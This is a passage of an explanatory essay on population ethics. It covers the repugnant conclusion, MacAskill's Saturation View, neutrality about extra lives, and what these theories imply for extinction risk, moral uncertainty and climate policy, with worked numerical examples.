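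Her alternative is parity, a fourth way for two things to compare besides better, worse and equally good. She has suggested, for example, that a bicycle and a wooden plank are on a par in bulkiness. If some worlds in the series are only on a par with the ones before them, we can no longer use transitivity to conclude that the last world is better than the first.

Chang thinks parity lets us keep the plausible idea that a large gain in numbers can compensate for a small loss in quality. But "compensate" must mean something fairly weak, because if enough extra people could always make the next world better, the repugnant conclusion would still follow. So there must be some world that no number of slightly worse-off people could improve on, which is what Thornley finds strange about incommensurability.

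### Whether any theory avoids it

In the handbook's fifteenth chapter, *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) argue that we should stop using the repugnant conclusion to test theories, because every plausible theory implies some version of it. They think we miss this because the usual examples compare whole worlds, whereas real choices add people to a world that already contains others.

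The average view is the clearest case. It ranks 1,000 people at welfare 100 above 200,000 at welfare 1 if no one else ever lives. Now suppose a million other people, whom our choice doesn't affect, live at welfare 0.

| People we add | Sum of welfare | Everyone who lives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 1,001,000 | 0.100 |
| 200,000 at 1 | 200,000 | 1,200,000 | 0.167 |
| 500,000 at 1 and 1,000 at −100 | 400,000 | 1,501,000 | 0.266 |

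On the average view, it is now better to add the 200,000 people whose lives are barely worth living. The third option is better still, even though it includes 1,000 people in misery.

In some cases the average view does worse than the total view. If the million unaffected people are at −10, adding 1,000 people at 100 raises the average to −9.89, while adding 200,000 people at 0 raises it to −8.33. Adding the 200,000 neutral lives is therefore better on the average view, whereas adding the 1,000 excellent lives is better on the total view.

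Budolfson and Spears prove a general result. They count a theory as implying the repugnant conclusion if, for any number of excellent lives, there is some background population to which it would be better to add enough barely good lives instead. Their main premise is that if we keep adding people at one welfare level, the population becomes about as good as an equally large one in which everyone is at that level. The total, average and variable-value views all satisfy it. (A variable-value view resembles the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones.)

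Critical-level views fit the proof less neatly because, according to a note in the chapter, they satisfy another of its premises only if we set the welfare scale as Broome does. This is a real limitation, since with the critical level at 5, adding people at welfare level 1 is never better than adding people at 100, whatever the background population.

Rank-discounting and lexical views reject the main premise, but Budolfson and Spears think these views have equally repugnant implications. On a lexical view like Carlson's, if opera belongs to the higher kind of welfare and pain to the lower, giving one person an extra minute of opera could outweigh filling everyone else's entire life with severe intestinal pain.

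Someone could object that implying the conclusion against every background is different from implying it only against some. If the million people in the table were at 50, adding the 200,000 people at 1 would lower the average and adding the 1,000 at 100 would raise it. Showing that both theories have some repugnant implication doesn't show that they are equally bad.

Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, partly answer this objection. They make plausible assumptions about how many people live over all of history and how well off they are, and also assume that adding people with good lives is an improvement in some very limited cases. They find that variable-value views still have implications that should seem repugnant to anyone who rejects the total view because it implies the repugnant conclusion.

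Budolfson and Spears think that the dispute matters less for policy than people assume. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, at an average wellbeing of 10. Adding 10 billion people at 50 would raise the all-time average to 13.6, while adding 20 billion at 45 would raise it to 15.8. The average view therefore favours the larger future, as the total view does, although people in it are slightly worse off than those in the smaller one. On climate, Budolfson and Spears expect both views to support cutting emissions as fast as politics allows.

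They suggest treating any remaining disagreement between theories like any other uncertain number in a policy model. With N people, average welfare Q and critical level c, a population's value is (Q − c) × N^α, where α is 0 for the average view and 1 for the total view. If c is zero, 1,000 people with average welfare 100 are better than 200,000 with average welfare 1 as long as α is below about 0.87. An analyst can check whether a recommendation holds across the plausible range of α.

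### Whether to trust the intuition

Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) says that four lines of argument support it, while the opposition rests on a bare intuition, which several factors may have distorted. Budolfson and Spears describe one such factor, which they trace to Broome and Torbjörn Tännsjö. We are bad at thinking about very large numbers, so we may underestimate the value of many billions of lives that are each barely worth living.

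Another handbook chapter, Gustafsson's "Our intuitive grasp of the repugnant conclusion" (2022), examines the intuition. Andreas Mogensen's "Against Large Number Scepticism", in *Ethics and Existence*, takes the other side.

Large numbers probably aren't the whole explanation. The example with 200,000 people has only as many people as a medium-sized city, and many people would still choose the 1,000 excellent lives. We can shrink the example to ten people at 100 and 2,000 at 1 without making the larger population much more attractive. The low welfare may be misleading us, because it is hard to imagine a life that is barely worth living without imagining a bad one.

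### The Saturation View

MacAskill and the philosopher Christian Tarsney have developed a new theory that attempts to avoid the repugnant conclusion. MacAskill (2026) announced it in April 2026 in *The Saturation View*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The full draft is Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026).

MacAskill begins with variety. He compares a world of vastly many people with excellent and very different lives to a world with the same number of exact copies of the best-off person among them. The total, average and critical-level views all imply that the world of copies is better, since each copy has at least as much welfare as the person it replaces. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better. He adds that the choice could become real if digital minds are possible, because people could copy them perfectly.

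His theory places every possible type of experience on a map, with similar types close together. A good experience adds value at its own point and at nearby points, but each further experience of the same kind adds less. The value of a world is the total from good experiences minus the corresponding total for bad ones.

In the draft's toy version, the map has nine cells, and a cell with intensity x has brightness x / (x + 1). An intensity of 1 gives 0.5 and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75, but brightness never reaches 1. Endless copies of one excellent experience can light at most six cells, so their value stays below 6, while the value of a varied world can get close to 9. The view avoids the repugnant conclusion because barely good experiences light only the central cell, so any number of them has a value below 1.

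The view escapes the Mere Addition Paradox by rejecting Dominance Addition and Non-Anti Egalitarianism, neither of which accounts for variety. MacAskill replaces them with versions that apply only when the types of experience stay the same. Because the view puts an upper limit on value, a tiny chance of something wonderful cannot outweigh a sufficiently good certainty, as it can on lexical views.

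The argument here depends mostly on the restriction on barely good experiences, which the draft justifies partly by the repugnance of the repugnant conclusion. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* therefore criticises the map, saying that MacAskill built it to fit his intuitions without independent facts to support it. MacAskill also has arguments that don't rely on that intuition. Barely positive welfare covers only a tiny part of the range of welfare, so it plausibly allows much less variety, and some experiences, such as creative insight, don't come in barely good forms.

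The view also fails Budolfson and Spears's test. Suppose all nine cells already have an intensity of a million. Adding 1,000 excellent experiences at 100 increases the world's value by about 0.0000001. Adding enough barely good ones increases it by about 0.000001, ten times as much, because they nearly fill the remaining gap in the central cell. The draft says the view avoids "Repugnant Addition", but Repugnant Addition is a stronger claim, which requires a single background to work for every number of excellent lives.

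Like this example, a more general objection depends on people whom the choice doesn't affect. One unit of intensity adds 0.5 to the world's value in an empty cell, but only about 0.0001 in a cell that already has an intensity of 99. A deeply happy life could therefore add almost nothing to the world's value because similar lives exist in a distant galaxy, and we may never be able to find out whether they do.

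MacAskill replies that each experience covers only a tiny part of the range of possible experiences, and that diminishing returns may set in only after an astronomical number of near-copies. Ancient Egyptians and aliens then make no difference unless their experiences closely resemble ours and there are enormously many of them. In ordinary cases, the view therefore gives much the same results as the total view. But the repugnant conclusion also concerns enormous populations, so it is hard to hold such cases against the total view while excusing them for this one.

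A commenter on *The Saturation View* argues that the theory doesn't avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The commenter reasons that there may be endlessly many distinct experiences, so people could have lives full of unique joys and agonies that almost cancel out, and the value of these lives would add up. That may not follow, since the draft puts a finite limit on the value of the whole map. But MacAskill accepts a version of the ordinary repugnant conclusion with such "rollercoaster" lives, which he doesn't find repugnant.

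He thinks suffering poses the most serious problem. If bad experiences also have diminishing returns, extra suffering matters very little in a world that already has enough of it. Suppose all nine cells have a negative intensity of 9,999 and there are no good experiences. Doubling the suffering in every cell lowers the world's value by about 0.00045. Adding a single good experience of intensity 0.001 raises it by about 0.001, so doing both makes the world better.

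If bad experiences add up instead, tiny chances of vast suffering dominate every decision. MacAskill argues that if we maximise expected value, any theory with a limit on how bad things can get will have implications like the one about doubling.

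## What the chapters imply about extinction and the long-run future

Suppose that a million billion (10^15) people will live good lives after us if humanity avoids extinction. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million then adds a billion good lives in expectation. On the total view, that is as good as creating a billion good lives for certain. The same cut saves, in expectation, about 8,000 of the eight billion people alive now, so nearly all its value comes from people who don't exist yet.

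Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds*, call this kind of reasoning an argument from astronomical scale. They cite estimates by Nick Bostrom that are far larger than 10^15. He estimates that a civilisation that settled the stars could support at least 10^32 lives of a century each, or 10^52 if the people were computer simulations. With 10^32 lives at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by even one in a billion billion would be worth 10^14 expected lives.

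In her Cambridge talk *Extinction risk and population ethics*, Greaves (2016) contrasts two attitudes to extinction. On the "dismissive view", extinction is bad because of the suffering involved, and the people who are never born are not victims. On the "serious view", the loss of those future lives is astronomically worse than the suffering. Greaves concludes that the serious view is correct, because the total view is the front-runner and every precise person-affecting view has absurd implications.

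However, she considers only the total, average and person-affecting views. Critical-level views also imply that the stakes are astronomical, but they may reverse the conclusion. Suppose 10^15 future people each have welfare 8. Their existence is worth 3 × 10^15 if the critical level is 5, but −2 × 10^15 if it is 10, in which case survival would be a disaster.

### Whether an extra good life makes the world better

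Many people think that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad in itself. Broome (2005) calls this "the intuition of neutrality" and says he shares it. He writes that we want the lives of existing people to go well but have no natural interest in having more people. In *Weighing Lives*, however, he concludes that we have to give up the intuition.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, tries to save the intuition. Suppose the neutral range runs from 0 to 10, like the critical range described earlier. Adding a person within this range can't always leave the world exactly as good as before, because adding someone at 8 is better than adding the same person at 4, so the two results can't both be equal to the original. Rabinowicz therefore says that the worlds with and without the extra person are incommensurate. On this view, creating 10^15 future people with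 welfare 8 is no improvement, but if they had welfare 12, which is above the range, each of them would make the world better.

Broome's most serious objection is that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it cancels out real harms. Rabinowicz illustrates the objection with four tiny worlds, though three are enough to show the problem.

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | doesn't exist |
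| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In world C, Eve is worse off than in A, and Cain is added, which is neutral. Broome thinks a bad thing plus a neutral thing should be bad, which would make C worse than A. But C is better than B, since Cain gains 2 and Eve loses only 1. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, which is impossible because B differs from A only by a neutral addition. So A is not better than C, and Cain's existence has cancelled Eve's loss.

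The same thing happens with extinction. Suppose it would lower the lifetime welfare of the eight billion people alive now from 8 to 4, a loss of 32 billion units. A critical-range view ranks survival above extinction only if survival scores higher at every critical level from 0 to 10. At level 10, the 10^15 future lives count as −2 × 10^15 units, which far outweighs the 32 billion, so survival isn't better. Someone who adopted this view to avoid longtermism would therefore also lose the ordinary reason for preventing extinction, that it would kill everyone.

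Thornley proves a more extreme version. One population has ten billion wonderful lives at welfare 100, and another has ten billion awful lives at −100. With the same range, adding 223 billion people at welfare 1 to the first population is enough to make it no better than the second.

Rabinowicz replies that "neutral" is ambiguous. If adding Cain left the value of the world unchanged, it couldn't cancel anything. But the intuition is only that adding him makes the world neither better nor worse, which leaves open whether adding him can offset a loss.

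Rabinowicz also points out that Broome's own theory has a similar problem. Broome believes there is a single neutral level but that its location is indeterminate. If it could be anywhere from 0 to 10, survival with future lives at 8 could be a vast gain if the level is below 8 and a vast loss if it is above 8. Broome concedes that knowing how to choose is "just as difficult" on his theory as on Rabinowicz's. Rabinowicz's reply shows that greedy neutrality is consistent, but most people who feel the intuition would still want to say that everyone's death is worse than survival.

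Rabinowicz's handbook chapter, *Getting Personal* (2022), redefines the neutral range so that a life within it is neutral for the person who lives it as well as for the world. Such a life is neither better nor worse for that person than never existing. This removes an awkward gap in the earlier version, in which a life could be good for the person living it without making the world better. Broome responds in the next chapter, *Loosening the Betterness Ordering of Lives* (2022).

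The new version is less useful to opponents of longtermism. To put future people at 8 inside the range, opponents now have to claim that those people's lives are no better for them than never existing. That is easy to believe about dull or painful lives, but hard to believe about the flourishing lives longtermists usually have in mind.

In *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, Bader thinks that what matters morally is what is good for people, and he rejects the idea that happiness makes the world better in some impersonal way. He objects that this idea treats people as containers for happiness. Parfit compared the repugnant conclusion to the greatest mass of milk being found in a heap of bottles that each hold one drop. Bader adds that critical-level views merely assume that each bottle leaks a little.

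That could still support the argument from scale if existing were better for someone than never existing, because each new life at 8 would then benefit somebody. Bader denies that it can be better. He accepts that one life can be better for a person than another, but someone who never exists has no life whose features could be compared. Rabinowicz disagrees, arguing that once a person exists, we can compare the state of affairs in which they live with the one in which they don't. On his view, we can sensibly wish, for a person's own sake, that they had never been born.

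Bader's view is same-number utilitarianism. If two populations are the same size, the one with more total welfare is better, even if they consist of different people. If their sizes differ, they can't be compared. His view therefore handles the non-identity problem when numbers are equal, and it implies that raising the welfare of 10^15 future people from 8 to 9 would be an enormous improvement. But it also implies that extinction can't be compared with survival, because the two outcomes contain different numbers of people.

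Bader's view also rules out many other comparisons that seem easy. Greaves pointed out in her talk that a million extremely happy people are clearly better than a million and one extremely miserable ones, which counts against any view of this kind. Almost any large policy changes how many people are born, so Bader's view would rarely rank real options for the long term.

Finneron-Burns asks instead what would make it wrong to cause or allow extinction, in her 2017 paper "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" She answers as a contractualist, holding that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. People who never exist can't reject anything, so the lives they would have had don't count, but the pain, early death and psychological trauma of existing people do. Extinction by violence would therefore be wrong, but it is much less clear that anything would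 be wrong if everyone freely decided not to have children.

The procreative asymmetry creates a further difficulty. If bad lives count against a future and good lives don't count in its favour, a future with 10^15 people looks bad even if only one in a thousand has a life not worth living, since that is a trillion bad lives. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) reviews the many problems with building the asymmetry into a complete theory, especially one that covers uncertain outcomes, and proposes general principles for doing so.

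Longtermists continue to work on these questions. *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025) includes Katie Steele's "Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives" and Andreas Mogensen's "Would a World Without Us Be Worse? Clues from Population Axiology".

### Whether value grows with numbers

Someone can agree that adding one good life makes the world better but deny that adding a billion such lives is a billion times as good. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people with welfare 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or create new people at 1.5. On the total view, creating new people is better if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. On the average view, raising everyone to 2 is always better, because adding people at 1.5 keeps the average below 1.5.

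Separability rules out the average view. Together with a few other assumptions (roughly, that it doesn't matter who has which welfare, that all populations are comparable, that helping someone at no cost to others is an improvement, and that value has no sudden jumps), it implies that a population's value is a sum with one term for each person:

V = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

Here w₁ is the first person's welfare, w₂ is the second's, and so on. On the total view, f(w) is w, and on a critical-level view it is w minus the critical level. Prioritarians choose an f that gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. In each case, 10^15 people at welfare 8 contribute 10^15 × f(8), however many other people exist. The argument from scale then works as long as f(8) is positive.

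Tarsney and Thomas cite a single handbook chapter on a technical point, referring readers to Thomas's "Separability and Population Ethics" for a detailed discussion of separability. Thornley's thesis similarly cites Carlson's chapter as a source for lexical views.

The best-known argument for separability is the Egyptology objection to the average view. It uses the earlier case of the couple deciding whether to have a child, with ancient Egyptians as the people in the distant past. Greaves finds it implausible that what we should do now could depend on Egyptology. The average view also makes the value of avoiding extinction depend on past welfare. If average welfare so far has been 5, a future with people at 8 raises the average, but if it has been 9, the same future lowers it.

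Tarsney and Thomas show that the average view can nevertheless support the argument from scale. Their reason is the background population, meaning everyone who will have existed whatever we choose. Suppose it has N members with average welfare m, and our choice determines the existence or welfare of k other people, whose total welfare is T. The average for the whole world is then

m + (T − mk) / (N + k).

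If N is much larger than k, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the best option is the one with the largest T − mk. A critical-level view with its level at m would recommend the same option.

The table applies this to their example, with 10^12 new people and a background of 10^15 others at 0.5.

| Option | Average with no background | Average with the background |
|---|---|---|
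| Change nothing | 1 | 0.500005 |
| Raise ten billion people from 1 to 2 | 2 | 0.500015 |
| Create 10^12 people at 1.5 | 1.495 | 0.501004 |

Raising existing people's welfare is better without the background, but creating new people is better with it, and the improvement is about 100 times as large. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for other theories, such as that various egalitarian views come to agree with prioritarianism. They also show that theories can converge on how much better one option is than another, which matters here because the argument from scale multiplies values by probabilities.

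How far this helps longtermists depends on the actual background population. If it consisted only of the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived, with an average welfare of 5, adding 10^15 future people at 8 would raise the average to almost 8, and adding a thousand times as many would hardly raise it further. For value to keep growing with the number of future people, the background must be much larger than the future population. Tarsney and Thomas think this is plausible, because the background includes animals and perhaps beings on other planets. At any time in its recent history, Earth has had trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals.

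The welfare of these creatures matters as much as their number. If most have lives close to neutral, their average welfare, m, is near zero and the average view behaves much like the total view. If m were above 8, the average view would count adding a future person with welfare 8 as a loss. The result makes the argument from scale less dependent on separability, but an average utilitarian would have to study the welfare of insects and aliens as well as that of ancient Egyptians.

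### Uncertainty about the theories

People who can't decide between these theories still have to act. When people are uncertain about what will happen, a popular rule is to maximise expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding these up. Bykvist (2013) describes this rule in *Evaluative uncertainty, environmental ethics, and consequentialism* before turning to uncertainty about what is valuable. His handbook chapter, "Evaluative Uncertainty and Population Ethics", is about this second kind of uncertainty in population ethics.

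Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017) that, as the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected moral value across theories pushes us towards the option that is best according to the total view and critical-level views, even if we think those views are probably false.

For example, suppose 10^15 future lives are at stake, and you are 99% confident that only people alive now matter and 1% confident in the total view. You can either save a million people for certain or reduce extinction risk by one in a million. Saving the million people counts as a million lives on both theories. Reducing the risk counts as about 8,000 lives if only people alive now matter and about a billion on the total view, so its expected value is about ten million lives, ten times that of saving the million people. A credence of about 0.1% in the total view is enough to make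 reducing the risk the better choice.

This calculation assumes that saving a life matters equally on both theories. There is no obvious way to check that. If saving an existing person mattered a thousand times as much on the first theory as on the total view, the calculation would strongly favor saving the million people.

The method also makes the repugnant conclusion hard to avoid in practice. Suppose you are 99% confident in the average view and 1% confident in the total view, and treat a unit of value as the same in both. Compare 1,000 people at welfare level 100 with 200,000 people at level 1. The first population is better by 99 units on the average view, and the second is better by 100,000 on the total view. The second therefore has the higher expected value, by about 900 units. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the method, including when it favours reducing extinction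 risk.

Large numbers also can't settle disagreements between the total view and critical-level views, because the stakes grow equally fast on both. If you are equally confident in the total view and in a critical-level view with its level at 20, each future life at welfare level 8 counts as +8 on the first and −12 on the second, for an expected value of −2. With a vast number of such lives, the expected value of survival is hugely negative. Longtermists who rely on Greaves and Ord's argument therefore still need to argue that future lives will be above any critical level we should take seriously.

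### Population size and climate change

Greaves's handbook chapter, "Optimum Population Size", considers whether there are too many or too few people now. It assumes the total view and finds no clear answer across a range of models. For longtermists, the effect of population size on extinction risk could easily matter most. If 10^15 future lives are at stake, an extra billion good lives this century bring no net gain if they raise the risk of extinction by more than one in a million.

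In her Cambridge talk, Greaves sketched an argument that a larger population would increase extinction risk. Most of the risk probably comes from new technology, and good institutions reduce it. Twice as many people may produce new technology almost twice as fast, but how much institutions improve depends much more on how much time passes. A larger population would therefore give institutions less time to catch up. She did not consider this conclusive, and in *Population as a global priority?* (2017) she again found it unclear how population size affects extinction risk.

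Broome wrote the handbook's chapter on climate change and population ethics. In his 2012 book on climate, he worried that we have to act on climate change without knowing how bad it is. A small chance of catastrophe may account for much of the expected harm, and the loss of population may be much of what would make a catastrophe bad, but we don't know how to value that loss. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2021) quotes this worry.

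Arrhenius and his co-authors give two replies. First, given the facts about climate change, all the theories may recommend the same policy. Second, the impossibility theorems concern populations of any size, but policy-makers need to compare only populations up to some limit, and within that limit a theory can satisfy restricted versions of all the conditions.

The second reply is more helpful for climate policy than for longtermism. On the total view, ten billion people at welfare 100 are better than any population of fewer than a trillion people at welfare 1. If no realistic climate policy could lead to a trillion people, the total view will never rank the population at welfare 1 higher when comparing such policies. But the argument from scale involves 10^15 people or more, and the total view ranks 10^15 people at welfare 1 as a thousand times as good as ten billion at welfare 100.
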